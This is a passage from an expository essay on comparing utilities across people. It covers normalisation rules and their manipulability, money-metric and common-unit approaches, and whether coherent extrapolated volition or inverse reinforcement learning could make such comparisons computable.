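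Normalising over each menu separately also leads to cycles. When there are only two options, each person's preferred option gets the top score and the other gets the bottom score, so the group in effect takes a majority vote, and a series of such votes can produce Condorcet's cycle. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, show that every rule based on the statistics of a single menu has this defect. They prefer to average over all the menus that might arise, which also allows some decisions to matter more to one person than to another. But people rarely know where an option lies among all the possible ones. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that they are defining the correct choice, not offering a practical method for finding it.

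Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, gives a reason to calculate normalised sums that even a sceptic about comparison can accept. Suppose an outcome achieves 80 per cent of the largest possible sum. Then no available outcome could give everyone more than 1.25 times as much utility, because its sum would exceed the maximum. This remains true if we multiply any person's utilities by a positive number, so it doesn't depend on the normalisation, but it does require a fixed zero for each person. The guarantee is weak because it only limits how much everyone could gain at once. An outcome that gives everything to one person can satisfy it perfectly.

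### Ignoring options that everyone would reject

In 1951 Arrow called range normalisation "extremely unsatisfactory" because an option like e can change the result. *Quantifying Inefficiency* avoids the problem by taking each person's range over the Pareto frontier alone. With or without e, the frontier consists of a, b and the gambles between them. Ann's utility on it runs from 0.05 to 1 and Ben's from 0 to 1. Ann's weight is then 1/0.95 times Ben's, and a and b tie. A tie always occurs when two people have only two Pareto optimal options, apart from gambles between them, because each person's better option is the other's worse one.

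The rule can choose between plans when one of them is a compromise. In the dispute over the house, the music room scores 1 for Ann and 0 for Ben, sharing scores 0.75 and 0.5, and the workshop scores 0 and 1. Sharing averages 0.625 and the other plans average 0.5, so choosing the music room would lose 0.125 per person. *Quantifying Inefficiency* derives this measure of loss, up to a choice of unit, from six axioms. Improving someone's position at no one else's expense must reduce the loss, and exchanging people's preferences must leave it unchanged. The loss from a gamble must be the average of the losses from its outcomes. Duplicating the whole situation must not change the difference in loss between two options, and at least one option must involve no loss.

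The remaining axiom is a version of independence. It requires that removing options not change the difference in loss between any two that remain, as long as each person's best option and worst Pareto optimal option stay equally good for her. Pareto optimal options can therefore affect the weights, even if no one wants the group to choose them. Suppose Ben suggests a further option, f, worth −1 to Ann and 1.01 to himself. It is Pareto optimal because Ben likes it very slightly more than b. Ann's range on the frontier grows to 2, which roughly halves her weight. The totals become 1 for a, about 1.52 for b and 1 for f, so f breaks the tie in Ben's favour, which the rule prevents e from doing.

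### Equal say

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defend variance normalisation with what they call the principle of equal say. They mostly discuss competing moral theories, but they intend their arguments to apply to people as well. A normalisation rule should give people equal influence over what the group decides, but equal influence is hard to define.

One test of a rule is whether it gives a utility function the same weight when the function is turned upside down. Suppose ten options are equally likely. Ann assigns 1 to one of them and 0 to the other nine, while Ben assigns 0 to one and 1 to the other nine. Ann's best option is 0.9 above her mean and Ben's is 0.1 above his, so the mean-to-maximum rule gives Ben nine times Ann's weight. This seems hard to justify, since his utility function is hers turned upside down. The range and variance rules both give them equal weight.

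Cotton-Barratt and colleagues then offer a geometric argument. If there are k equally likely options, we can treat a utility function as a point in a space with k dimensions, using the utility of each option as a coordinate. The constant functions lie along a straight line. An agent with a constant function has no influence on the group's choice, and it seems natural that her influence should grow as her function moves away from that line. The nearest constant function assigns her mean utility m to everything, so her distance from the line is

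√([u(x₁) − m]² + … + [u(xₖ) − m]²) = √k · σ.

With ordinary Euclidean distance, giving everyone the same distance therefore means giving everyone the same standard deviation, which is variance normalisation. If we instead measure distance by the largest difference in any one coordinate, the same argument leads to range normalisation. If we add up the absolute differences, it leads to a rule that equalises the average distance from the median. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer Euclidean distance because it treats all directions in the space alike, but they concede that it isn't obviously correct here.

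Their other argument comes from the study of voting power, which measures how likely a vote is to change the result. Suppose we know nothing about what the rest of the group wants, and we give Ann a tiny amount of extra weight. The chance that this tips the group from y to x is proportional to how much more she likes x, which is u(x) − u(y). When it does, she gains u(x) − u(y), so her expected gain is proportional to the square of that difference. For two options drawn at random, the average of that square is 2σ², where σ² is the variance of her utilities. So if everyone is to benefit equally from a little extra weight, everyone must have the same variance.

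If we count only her chance of tipping the decision, and not how much she gains, the differences are no longer squared, and the argument supports equalising the average absolute difference between two options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think it more natural to include the gain. They conclude that variance normalisation is the best rule of this statistical kind because it is the only one that both arguments support.

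Both arguments need a probability for each option. The table showed how much these probabilities can matter, because removing d is the same as reducing its probability from a quarter to zero. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose using the decision-maker's fundamental prior, the probabilities she would assign before seeing any evidence, so that the weights won't change as she learns. But Ann and Ben may have different priors, and each might prefer the weights that follow from their own. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues answer that groups have to settle on one set of probabilities anyway. When people disagree about probabilities, a group can't always respect their unanimous preferences and still have coherent preferences. That is true, but under variance normalisation the shared probabilities also determine how much each person counts.

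### One agent with several possible utility functions

The same problem can arise for a single agent who isn't sure what to value. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine Sophie, who is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism on which value must lie between that of ten billion lives of agony and that of ten billion happy lives. She gives the remaining 1 per cent to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying.

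Under range normalisation, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as going from the best possible world to the worst is on the utilitarian theory. If Sophie's family has four members and the utilitarian range is 20 billion lives, saving them is worth about 0.0000000002 on the utilitarian scale. Lying loses 1 on the absolutist scale, or 0.01 after we allow for her low confidence in absolutism. She would therefore have to tell the truth, even if she were far less confident in absolutism. Compared with range normalisation, variance normalisation gives less weight to a theory that, like absolutism, puts nearly all options at one of two levels, and more weight to a theory whose extreme values are very rare.

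The mathematician Stuart Armstrong worked on this problem with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord. An agent that thinks two utility functions are equally likely to be its own must fix their scales before it can average them, even though its case seems simpler than a group's because it has no one to threaten or deceive. In a later summary, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong wrote that "in a certain sense, this work failed", because he and his collaborators had not found a rule that was clearly right. The 2020 paper's conclusion is more confident, though the paper also calls its case for variance tentative.

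Armstrong distinguishes individual normalisations, which scale each utility function on its own, from collective ones, which take all the functions into account. He counts the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions as collective. He also reports that if a normalisation of either kind always leads to a Pareto optimal outcome and doesn't make one member a dictator, it can neither satisfy the independence condition nor be immune to lying.

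### Exaggeration

Normalisation prevents the simplest kind of lie. Aziz points out that if a group distributes goods to maximise the sum of reported utilities, someone who reports enormous utilities for everything will get everything. Once the group normalises the reports, a person who multiplies all their utilities by a million doesn't change the result.

But people can still change the shape of their reports. In the four-option example, b beats a under range normalisation only because Ann admits that b is worth 0.05 to her. If she reports 0 instead, a, b and c each total 1. If the group breaks the tie by lot, her expected utility rises from 0.05 to 0.35.

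We can work out the best report for a voter who expects her score for an option to affect its chance of winning in proportion to p(x). If v(x) is the score she reports, her expected gain is proportional to the sum of

p(x) · v(x) · [u(x) − m].

Under range normalisation, the utility v(x) that an agent reports for option x must lie between 0 and 1. The agent does best to report 1 for every option above its mean utility and 0 for every option below it. If everyone does this, the group is using approval voting, in which people mark the options they find acceptable. An agent that could not lie but could change its own preferences would have a reason to make them as extreme as those reports.

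Under variance normalisation, a voter can report any scores whose variance is 1. She benefits most when the covariance between her scores and her true utilities is largest, which happens when the two are proportional. She therefore does best by reporting honestly, because exaggerating some differences between options leaves less variance for the others.

This result depends on her expecting the options to win with the same probabilities that the rule uses. Suppose the rule treats all four options as equally likely, but Ben thinks that only a and b have a real chance. He has no reason to use any of his variance on c and d, so he reports −1 for a, 1 for b and 0 for the others. His standard deviation is about 0.71, and the totals become 0.93 for a and 1.53 for b, so his lie switches the group's choice from a to b.

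Ann can respond in the same way by reporting 1 for a, −1 for b and 0 for the others. All four options then have a total of 0, including d, the worst option for both of them. With range normalisation, strategic reports give d a total of 0 and the other three a total of 1, so the group never chooses d. Voters in real elections usually have their own views about which candidates can win. A rule that rewards honesty when everyone shares the same beliefs may therefore do worse in practice than one that is easier to manipulate but does less damage when manipulated.

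### Small wants and hopeless ones

Even if everyone reports honestly, a normalisation rule can give a lot of weight to someone who cares about very little. Range normalisation gives L's lamp a value of 1 and each of T's ten wants a value of 0.1, so the lamp counts as much as all ten. If each want has an independent 50% chance of being satisfied, L's standard deviation is 0.5 and T's is about 0.158. Variance normalisation then values the lamp at 2 and each of T's wants at about 0.63, so the lamp counts as much as about 3.2 of them. Under both rules, L's want counts for more than any one of T's, even if L's want is in some sense very weak.

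How strong this objection is depends on the purpose of normalisation, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three. Someone might claim that the normalised utilities show how people really compare. She might think the true comparison is different, but adjust the scales so that nobody's strong preferences dominate the group. Or she might think there is no true comparison and use the rule to reach a fair agreement. If L and T are two citizens with one vote each, it may be fair to give L's single concern as much influence as T's ten. It is much less plausible that the lamp really matters to L as much as all ten conditions matter to T, unless we accept Hausman's view that preferences contain nothing else to compare.

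A large want that nobody can satisfy has the opposite effect. Suppose two agents, A and B, have the same preferences about everyday matters, which cover a range of 1 for each of them. A also wants the number of stars in the Milky Way to be odd, and this want covers a range of 9. A's total range is therefore 10, so range normalisation divides all of A's utilities by 10. Everyday matters now cover only a tenth of A's scale but still cover all of B's. If A and B both want the last seat on a train, and it is worth 0.5 to each of them on the original scales, it counts as 0.05 for A and 0.5 for B.

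So B gets its way in nearly every dispute, and if either of them is the utility monster, it is B. A would dominate only in a decision that could affect the number of stars, since that desire covers nine tenths of its scale. As long as no one can change the number, the desire just reduces the weight of everything else A wants, and A would do better if it could hide the desire or get rid of it.

Normalising only over feasible options would solve the problem, because the number of stars is the same whichever option the group chooses. Both agents would then have a range of 1. But the kindergarten case suggested that infeasible outcomes should count. It isn't easy to find a rule that includes the deaths of the other children and excludes the stars, unless the rule depends on what the outcomes are and not just on how the agents rank them.

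Under variance normalisation, the result depends on how likely the number is to be odd. If the chance is one half, and everyday matters have a standard deviation of 0.5, A's weight on those matters is about 11 per cent of B's. If astronomers became 99.9 per cent sure that the number was odd, and the group updated its probabilities, A's weight would rise to about 87 per cent of B's. A discovery in astronomy would therefore give A more influence over who gets the seat. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would avoid this change by keeping the original prior, but A would then keep its low weight even after everyone knew that its wish had come true.

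### A scale fixed at the poverty line

A rule can avoid depending on a list of options by fixing each person's scale at a particular level of consumption. *Quantifying Inefficiency* describes a 2021 paper by the economists Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber, in which each outcome specifies how much every living person consumes, and people care only about their own consumption. Fleurbaey and Zuber give axioms for normalising utilities so that everyone has the same marginal utility at a poverty line. The rule divides each person's utility function u by u′(z), the rate at which her utility rises with consumption at the poverty line z.

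Suppose the line is £10,000 a year, Ann's utility is the logarithm of her consumption, and Ben's is the square root of his. After normalisation, an extra pound adds 1 unit of utility for each of them at £10,000. At £40,000 it adds 0.25 for Ann and 0.5 for Ben. Adding an imaginary outcome that Ben would hate doesn't affect the normalisation, because it doesn't change the slope of his utility function at the line. The rule also works for the miser, whom range normalisation can't handle because he has no best outcome.

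The miser also shows what can go wrong if a group adds up the results. An extra pound is worth 1 to him however rich he is, but less than 1 to Ann or Ben once they are above the line. The group would therefore take everything Ann and Ben have above £10,000 and give it to the miser. The rule also requires everybody to consume something measurable in the same units, so we can't apply it to L, which consumes nothing, or to the creature that cares only about magnetic fields.

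## A common unit of utility found in the outcomes

The poverty-line rule relates people's scales by making an extra pound at the line worth the same to everybody. In *Games and Decisions* (1957), R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa complained that there seems to be no "outside thing" that two people could both measure to find out how their units of utility are related. Economists have since tried to supply one, first with money and more recently with changes to the outcomes themselves.

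### Money as the yardstick

*Who's afraid of aggregating money metrics?* (Bosmans, Decancq and Ooghe, 2018) defines a person's money-metric utility as the smallest income that would let her buy something she likes at least as much as what she has. Economists calculate it at fixed reference prices. Suppose Ann drinks only tea and has ten packets, while Ben drinks only coffee and has eight. If the reference price of both is £1 a packet, her money-metric utility is £10 and his is £8. Calculating these numbers doesn't require knowing how people choose between gambles, and they are all in pounds, so one might want to add them up.

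But the reference prices can determine who has the higher utility. If coffee costs £2 a packet, Ben's money-metric utility is 16 and he overtakes Ann, although nobody's tastes or possessions have changed. Bosmans and colleagues leave the choice of prices open. They mention, as one pragmatic solution, relying only on comparisons that hold across a set of prices.

Judging outcomes by the sum of money-metric utility can also count against transfers from rich to poor. Suppose bread costs £1 a loaf and wine £1 a bottle, and two people have the same tastes. Each wants a set amount of wine with her bread, and the ratio of wine to bread rises as she gets richer: 1 bottle with 2 loaves, 2.25 with 3, 6.25 with 5 and 9 with 6. Any extra wine is useless to her. The poorer person has 2 loaves and 1 bottle, worth £3, and the richer has 6 loaves and 9 bottles, worth £15. Moving 1 loaf and 2 bottles from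 the richer to the poorer lowers the sum from £18 to £16.50, because each then has 0.75 bottles she can't use.

| | Before | After | Useful wine after | Money metric before | Money metric after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer person | 2 loaves, 1 bottle | 3 loaves, 3 bottles | 2.25 bottles | £3 | £5.25 |
| Richer person | 6 loaves, 9 bottles | 5 loaves, 7 bottles | 6.25 bottles | £15 | £11.25 |

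The poorer person gains £2.25 and the richer loses £3.75, so the total falls by £1.50. With other tastes, the loss could be arbitrarily large. Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson, who raised this problem in 1988, concluded that welfare analysis based on money metrics is flawed. Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet concluded instead that society should use money metrics but give absolute priority to the worst off, because every transfer of this kind is acceptable only under such a rule.

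Bosmans and colleagues reject the assumption, behind both conclusions, that every transfer from rich to poor must be an improvement. In the example, each person ends up with 0.75 of a bottle that is no use to her, and this waste accounts for the missing £1.50. They require society to approve only transfers that cause no such waste. They prove that, given this principle and four other axioms, society must rank distributions by money-metric utilities, though it may care about inequality as much or as little as it likes. However, one of the four assumes that society compares people by numbers of this general kind and counts those with equal numbers as equally well off. Bosmans and colleagues acknowledge that this rests on value judgements.

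### A change worth the same to everyone

Suppose a town has to decide how many hectares of park, x₁, and how many library books, x₂, to provide. Ann's utility is x₁ + ln x₂ and Ben's is x₁ + 2 ln x₂. An extra t hectares adds t to both utilities whatever x₁ and x₂ are, so a hectare can serve as their common unit. Doubling the number of books adds about 0.69 to Ann's utility and 1.39 to Ben's. Saying that Ben gains twice as much as Ann then means that he would give up twice as much park for the extra books.

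Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, extend this idea to cases where no physical good will do. They define a virtual commodity as a family of changes to the world, one for each amount t. Write φₜ(x) for the outcome that results from adding t units of the commodity to outcome x. Adding nothing must leave the outcome as it is, and adding t units and then s more must be the same as adding s + t at once:

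φ₀(x) = x  and  φₛ(φₜ(x)) = φₛ₊ₜ(x).

Adding hectares meets these conditions. So does multiplying both the park and the library by eᵗ. If the outcomes are lotteries, the change can be a shift of probability from bad prizes to good ones. A virtual commodity is a unit for a utility function u if

u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

for every outcome x and every amount t that it is possible to add. Caradonna and Raines call several people's utilities interpersonally comparable if one virtual commodity is a unit for all of them. Because we can describe the changes without mentioning anyone's preferences, they offer the commodity as the "outside thing" that Luce and Raiffa could not find.

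A common unit must be something that everybody always wants more of, and adding the same amount of it to two outcomes must never reverse anyone's preference between them. If two people have exactly opposite preferences, no change benefits both, so they have no common unit.

A utility function and its exponential can't share a unit either. Suppose Ann and Ben have the same preferences, but we represent hers by u and his by eᵘ. If some amount of the commodity raises Ann's utility from 0 to 1, it raises Ben's from 1 to about 2.72, a gain of 1.72. If the same amount then raises hers from 1 to 2, it raises his from 2.72 to 7.39, a gain of 4.67. Whatever adds t to her utility multiplies his by eᵗ, so no commodity can always add t to both. Doubling u also rules out a shared unit, because whatever adds t to u adds 2t to 2u. Caradonna and Raines prove in general that two utility functions for the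 same preferences share a unit only if they differ by a constant.

This definition implies that two people with identical preferences gain equally from any change. Jevons would object that it rules out his thousandfold difference without any evidence against it. Caradonna and Raines do not claim to have such evidence, since they say their utilities need not match what anyone feels. They claim that a planner can consistently treat the numbers as amounts of one thing.

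### A geometric test

We can check whether a group's utility functions share a unit without searching through every possible change. At each outcome, a person's utility function has a gradient, an arrow that points in the direction in which her utility rises fastest and whose length gives the rate. Caradonna and Raines prove, under a mild regularity condition, that the functions share a unit if and only if there is no outcome at which some weighted sum of the arrows is zero, where the weights add up to 1 and may be negative.

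Such a sum rules out a common unit. Adding a little of a common unit would raise everyone's utility at a rate of 1, so a weighted sum of the utilities, with weights adding up to 1, would also rise at a rate of 1. But if the weighted arrows cancel, the weighted sum of the utilities doesn't change. The utilities u and 2u therefore have no common unit, because twice the first arrow minus the second is zero, and the weights 2 and −1 add up to 1. In the town, Ann's arrow is (1, 1/x₂) and Ben's is (1, 2/x₂). These never lie along the same line, so they can't cancel.

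Utilities measured in money can also fail the test. Caradonna and Raines describe three households whose money-metric utilities, all at the same reference prices, have arrows that cancel at one outcome when weighted by 6, −9 and 4. The weights add up to 1, so no virtual commodity is a unit for all three households, even though every figure is in pounds. The logarithms of the same figures do share a unit, which is an equal proportional increase in everything a household consumes.

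This difference can reverse a decision about taxes. Suppose two reforms raise equal revenue, one by making the first good more expensive and the other by doing the same to the second. Measured in logarithms, the households' losses total 0.65 under the first reform and 0.88 under the second, so a planner would choose the first. Measured in money metrics, they total 1.55 and 1.31, so she would choose the second. The third household has twice the income of each of the others and spends four fifths of it on the first good, and its losses count for more in money than in logarithms. Caradonna and Raines call the money-metric sum incoherent, and they note that Paul Samuelson, one of the economists who introduced the measure, called such sums a "perversion". But the logarithms count a 1 per cent loss equally for rich and poor households, and the lack of a common unit would not be enough to persuade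 someone who disagreed with that.

### Why the planner adds

Suppose people's utilities share a unit, so a planner can compare their gains and losses but not their levels. Her ranking of outcomes must then stay the same if she adds a different constant to each person's utilities or multiplies everyone's by the same positive number. Suppose she also treats people alike, favours any change that helps someone and harms nobody, and compares two outcomes using only people's utilities in those two. Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner who meets these conditions, most of which come from Arrow, must rank outcomes by the sum of utilities.

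Suppose there are only two people, Ann and Ben, with utilities of 5 and 0 in outcome x, and 3 and 2 in outcome y. Subtracting 3 from Ann's utility in both outcomes leaves them with 2 and 0 in x, and 0 and 2 in y. These differ only in who gets which number, so a planner who treats people alike must be indifferent between them. Subtracting a constant from Ann's utility can't change the planner's ranking, so she must also have been indifferent between the original x and y. The same argument works for any two outcomes with equal sums. If one sum is larger, the planner prefers that outcome because she favours improvements that harm no one.

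The economists d'Aspremont and Gevers proved a theorem of this kind in 1977, but they assumed that people's units of utility were comparable. Ten years later, Arrow told an interviewer that he would like to be a utilitarian but had "nowhere those utilities come from". Caradonna and Raines offer an answer, but a planner can use it only if she has a way to choose the unit.

### Too many units

In the town, doubling Ben's numbers changes his utility to 2x₁ + 4 ln x₂. A hectare is no longer a common unit, since it now adds 1 for Ann and 2 for Ben. But we can get a common unit by adding 1.5 hectares of park and cutting the library to about 61 per cent of its size, which lowers ln x₂ by 0.5. Ann then gains 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and Ben gains 3 − 2 = 1. The doubled numbers are therefore just as comparable, by the definition, as the original ones. We could find a suitable mixture of park and books for any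 other multiplier, so the theory doesn't determine how Ben's utility compares with Ann's.

Caradonna and Raines acknowledge that choosing among units can require further economic or moral considerations. A hectare of park seems a more natural unit than a larger park with a smaller library, but we can't infer from this that the hectare matters equally to both people. In this respect, choosing a unit resembles List's stipulation that everyone gains equally by moving from deprivation to saturation.

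The definition also treats identical and nearly identical preferences very differently. It permits only a multiplier of 1 if Ben's utility is x₁ + ln x₂, exactly like Ann's, but every multiplier if his utility is x₁ + 1.001 ln x₂. In the second case, we could double his numbers by choosing a unit such that 0.001 of it consists of 0.501 extra hectares and a library 39 per cent smaller. This unit meets the definition, though few people would accept it as a standard of measurement.

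Larger groups have less freedom to choose their scales. Suppose Carla's utility is x₁ + 1.5 ln x₂, so a hectare is a common unit for Ann, Ben and Carla. If we double Ben's numbers and use the mixture of 1.5 hectares and fewer books as the unit, Carla gains only 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75 from it. We then have to multiply her numbers by 4/3 to make this gain 1, so choosing Ann's and Ben's scales settles hers. Some groups have no common unit. Near any given outcome, a sufficiently diverse group that has one can choose it by setting at most d + 1 numbers, where d is the number of dimensions along which outcomes vary.

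### Units made of probability

The theory requires outcomes that vary continuously along at least two dimensions. Ann and Ben's three plans for the house don't vary this way, but gambles that assign each plan a probability do. A shift of probability can then serve as the unit, though the plan favored depends on which shift is chosen. The music room, sharing and the workshop were worth 40, 30 and 0 to Ann, and 0, 5 and 10 to Ben.

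| Probability moved to sharing | Ann's gain | Ben's gain | Multiplier for Ben's numbers | Plan with the largest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points from the music room, 3 from the workshop | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | Music room |
| 5 points from the music room, 3 from the workshop | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | Sharing |

Each row gives a sum of the kind Harsanyi's theorem describes. According to Caradonna and Raines, the theorem doesn't supply the weights because a group can shift probability in many directions that benefit everyone, and each direction implies its own weights.

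They then consider people who all prefer more money to less, and so agree on the best and worst prizes. Moving a given amount of probability from the worst prize to the best raises each person's utility by the same fraction of her range. If that change is the unit, the planner maximises the same sum as relative utilitarianism. Another possible unit is a change that raises everyone's utility, measured from the worst prize, by the same proportion. The comparable utilities are then the logarithms of these measured utilities. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers, so the planner maximises their product, which is the Nash function with the worst prize as its zero.

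If the group's preferences are sufficiently diverse, only these rules and combinations of them are possible. Each person's comparable utility must have the form

(1/a) · ln(a·v + b),

apart from a constant, where v is her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility measured from the worst prize. The number a is the same for everyone, but b can differ. When b is 0 for everyone, the formula gives the Nash function. As a approaches 0, differences in the formula approach differences in v/b, which gives Harsanyi's weighted sum. With three prizes, it takes at least three people for this result to apply, so it places no restriction on Ann and Ben alone.

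Caradonna and Raines take the result as a reply to Sen and Weymark, who both complained that Harsanyi had no good reason to add up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities instead of some other function of them. Among diverse people, most other functions, such as the squares of those utilities, have no common unit. But someone with independent grounds for thinking that welfare is the square of utility can reply that welfare has no common unit of this kind, and that planners should stop asking for one.

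### Comparisons in a group's own choices

A group's decisions might also show how it compares its members' utilities. Under Harsanyi's rule, an observer can't separate the members' weights from their utility scales. In *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2025), Mononen shows that this problem can disappear when the group doesn't maximise a plain sum.

Suppose a group cares only about whichever of Ann and Ben is worse off, and someone gradually moves resources from Ben to Ann. The group approves while Ann is worse off and starts to object once Ben is. An observer can infer that the group regards them as equally well off at the point where it starts to object. Doubling only Ben's utility numbers would make the two utilities equal at a different point, which wouldn't match the group's choices. Mononen considers rules that calculate weighted sums of utilities using several possible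 sets of weights, then value the outcome by the lowest sum. If every redistribution that helps one member and harms another would change the group's evaluation in some situation, the group's choices determine both the weights and everyone's utilities, up to a single positive affine transformation applied to everyone. A rule that mixes the average utility with the lowest utility meets this condition as long as it gives the lowest some extra importance.

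Mononen's method gives comparisons of utility levels as well as a rate of exchange. But these are the comparisons the group makes. A group prejudiced against Ben would begin to object at a different point, and its comparisons could be read from its choices just as easily.

### A common unit for the lamp

An agent that wants very little can share a unit of utility with others. L's utility was 1 with the lamp on and 0 with it off, while T gave a value of 0.1 to each of ten conditions, including the lamp. One possible unit is the gain from shifting probability from the outcome where no condition holds to the one where all ten do. L and T gain equally from this shift, so the lamp matters ten times as much to L as to T, just as it did under range normalisation. The theory also permits us to use a shift from no conditions to the lamp alone. On their current scales, L gains ten times as much as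 T from that shift, so we have to multiply T's utilities by ten to make it the unit, and the lamp then matters equally to both.

It assumes that no agent is wholly indifferent. This assumption is necessary because no change can add t to a utility that never varies. An indifferent agent's gradient is zero everywhere, so giving that gradient a weight of 1 and all the others a weight of 0 makes the whole group fail the test. A planner would have to leave the agent out before looking for a common unit.

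L and T don't have this problem, but their common unit measures only gains and losses. We can't use it to determine whether L, with its lamp on, is now better off than T, with nine of its ten conditions satisfied.

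## Whether coherent extrapolated volition would make comparison computable

A planner looking for a common unit starts from what people want now, but some of those wants rest on mistakes. A very capable AI system might work out what people would want without those mistakes, and one might hope that it could then calculate whose preferences are better fulfilled. The best-known description of such a process is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky (2004) proposed for deciding what a superintelligent AI should do, not for comparing people.

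### What Yudkowsky proposed

Yudkowsky imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but Yudkowsky says Fred's volition is to have box B, since he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

CEV extends this idea to everything people might want. An AI would work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they want to be, and had developed further together. A desire that involves no factual mistake can still be excluded because the person wants to be better. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred, Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

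Extrapolation may not give a clear answer. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is inconsistency, as when Fred wouldn't want a banana if he had one but would complain if he didn't. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. Each of these reduces how much a wish should influence the AI, especially if the wish is to make something happen rather than prevent it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but is probably a good reason to stop people destroying it. If there is too much spread and muddle, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down rather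 than guess.

A wish is coherent if many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree on it and no strong disagreement opposes it. Yudkowsky says a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent, so this isn't a majority vote. He gives no formula, but if strengths add up, the 10 per cent outweigh the 60 per cent only when their preference is on average more than six times as strong. The AI therefore has to compare the strengths of different people's preferences before it can tell whether a wish is coherent. Yudkowsky mentions stronger emotions and more settled philosophy as greater support, but Jevons's doubts about comparing feelings apply to these emotions too.

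### Extrapolating people together or separately

In Yudkowsky's version, people influence one another as they develop. He says the AI shouldn't extrapolate the person you would become if you made your decisions alone in a padded cell. Extrapolated people might therefore talk until they agreed on a rate of exchange between their utilities, as Narens and Skyrms's Adam and Eve did over the dishes. But Adam and Eve's rate depended on how far each moved towards the other, and so could a rate that better informed people reached after a longer conversation.

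*CEV-inspired models*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, describes extrapolating each person separately and then merging the results. The AI calculates how each person would resolve the inconsistencies in her preferences if someone asked her to. This yields a utility function for each person, if we ignore complications such as a refusal to choose. The AI then normalises these functions and adds them up.

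This version suggests a hopeful argument about comparison:

1. Extrapolation gives each agent one definite utility function.
2. We can put these functions on one scale.
3. A sufficiently capable system could calculate the functions, the scale and each agent's position on it.
4. So it could calculate whose preferences are better fulfilled.

Yudkowsky doesn't make this argument, and he wrote that human psychology doesn't run on utility functions. But much work on AI assumes something close to the first premise. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that several methods of training AI systems on human behaviour or feedback assume that a reward or utility function models human preferences well.

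### Telling wants from mistakes

One of these methods is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers someone's reward function from what they do. A reward function assigns a value to each action in each situation. Because people make mistakes, their choices don't always show what they value most, so the system also has to infer a planner, the process that turns someone's reward function into behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone determines neither the reward function nor the planner.

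Suppose Carla always takes tea when someone offers her tea or coffee. Here are three explanations:

| Value of tea | Value of coffee | How Carla chooses | Degree of fulfilment with tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | She takes what she values most | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | She takes what she values least | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | She takes tea whatever she values | Undefined |

Each explanation correctly predicts what she does. We can construct similar explanations for any behaviour, however complicated, because for any reward function, some planner would produce exactly that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation wouldn't exclude any of these explanations.

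Reversing a reward function turns a degree of fulfilment of D into 1 − D, because the best and worst outcomes change places. Suppose Ann's behaviour suggests that she is at 0.9, while Ben is at 0.6. Ann's preferences then seem better fulfilled. But if Ann consistently acts against her own preferences, her reward function is the reverse of the one her behaviour suggests, so she is at 0.1 and Ben's preferences are better fulfilled. An observer who saw only their behaviour could not tell which is true.

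Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't reliably tell us what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, called its Kolmogorov complexity. Given any correct pair of planner and reward function, we can calculate the person's behaviour in one short step by applying the planner to the reward function. Another short step takes us from the behaviour to a strange explanation, such as one on which the person values nothing and always acts this way. The strange explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest one possible. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also adds very little length, so the exact opposite of a true account of someone's wants is almost as simple as the true account.

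The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, because an odd enough one could give the true explanation the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that explanations people would find reasonable are much more complex than the strange ones. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable explanation would have to specify the size of this error for each person and why it seems larger for chocolate than for wine.

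Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the system needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Observation can't supply these assumptions, but people must already share some of them, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

CEV might use more than behaviour, since Yudkowsky considered giving the AI a complete readout of a person's brain. That could help rule out the third explanation if the readout showed that Carla's brain weighs tea against coffee. But someone would still have to decide which processes in her brain count as wants and which as errors. Yudkowsky makes this kind of assumption when he wants to respect who Fred hopes to become, because he treats Fred's belief that hatred is no excuse as part of what Fred really wants and Fred's hatred as a distortion.

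### Where reflection might lead

Even if a system knew what someone wants now, it might find that reflection could change her wants in several ways. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, another LessWrong post, compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to be chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve a puzzle about cellular automata. In other circumstances, the hunter-gatherer might have become a vegetarian mathematician. The post concludes that there is nothing he really wants apart from his circumstances. One reader replied that what he wants can depend on circumstances without being arbitrary, because we can ask what principles he would use to decide in each case. But those principles give him a single utility function only if they don't depend on the order in which he learned things.

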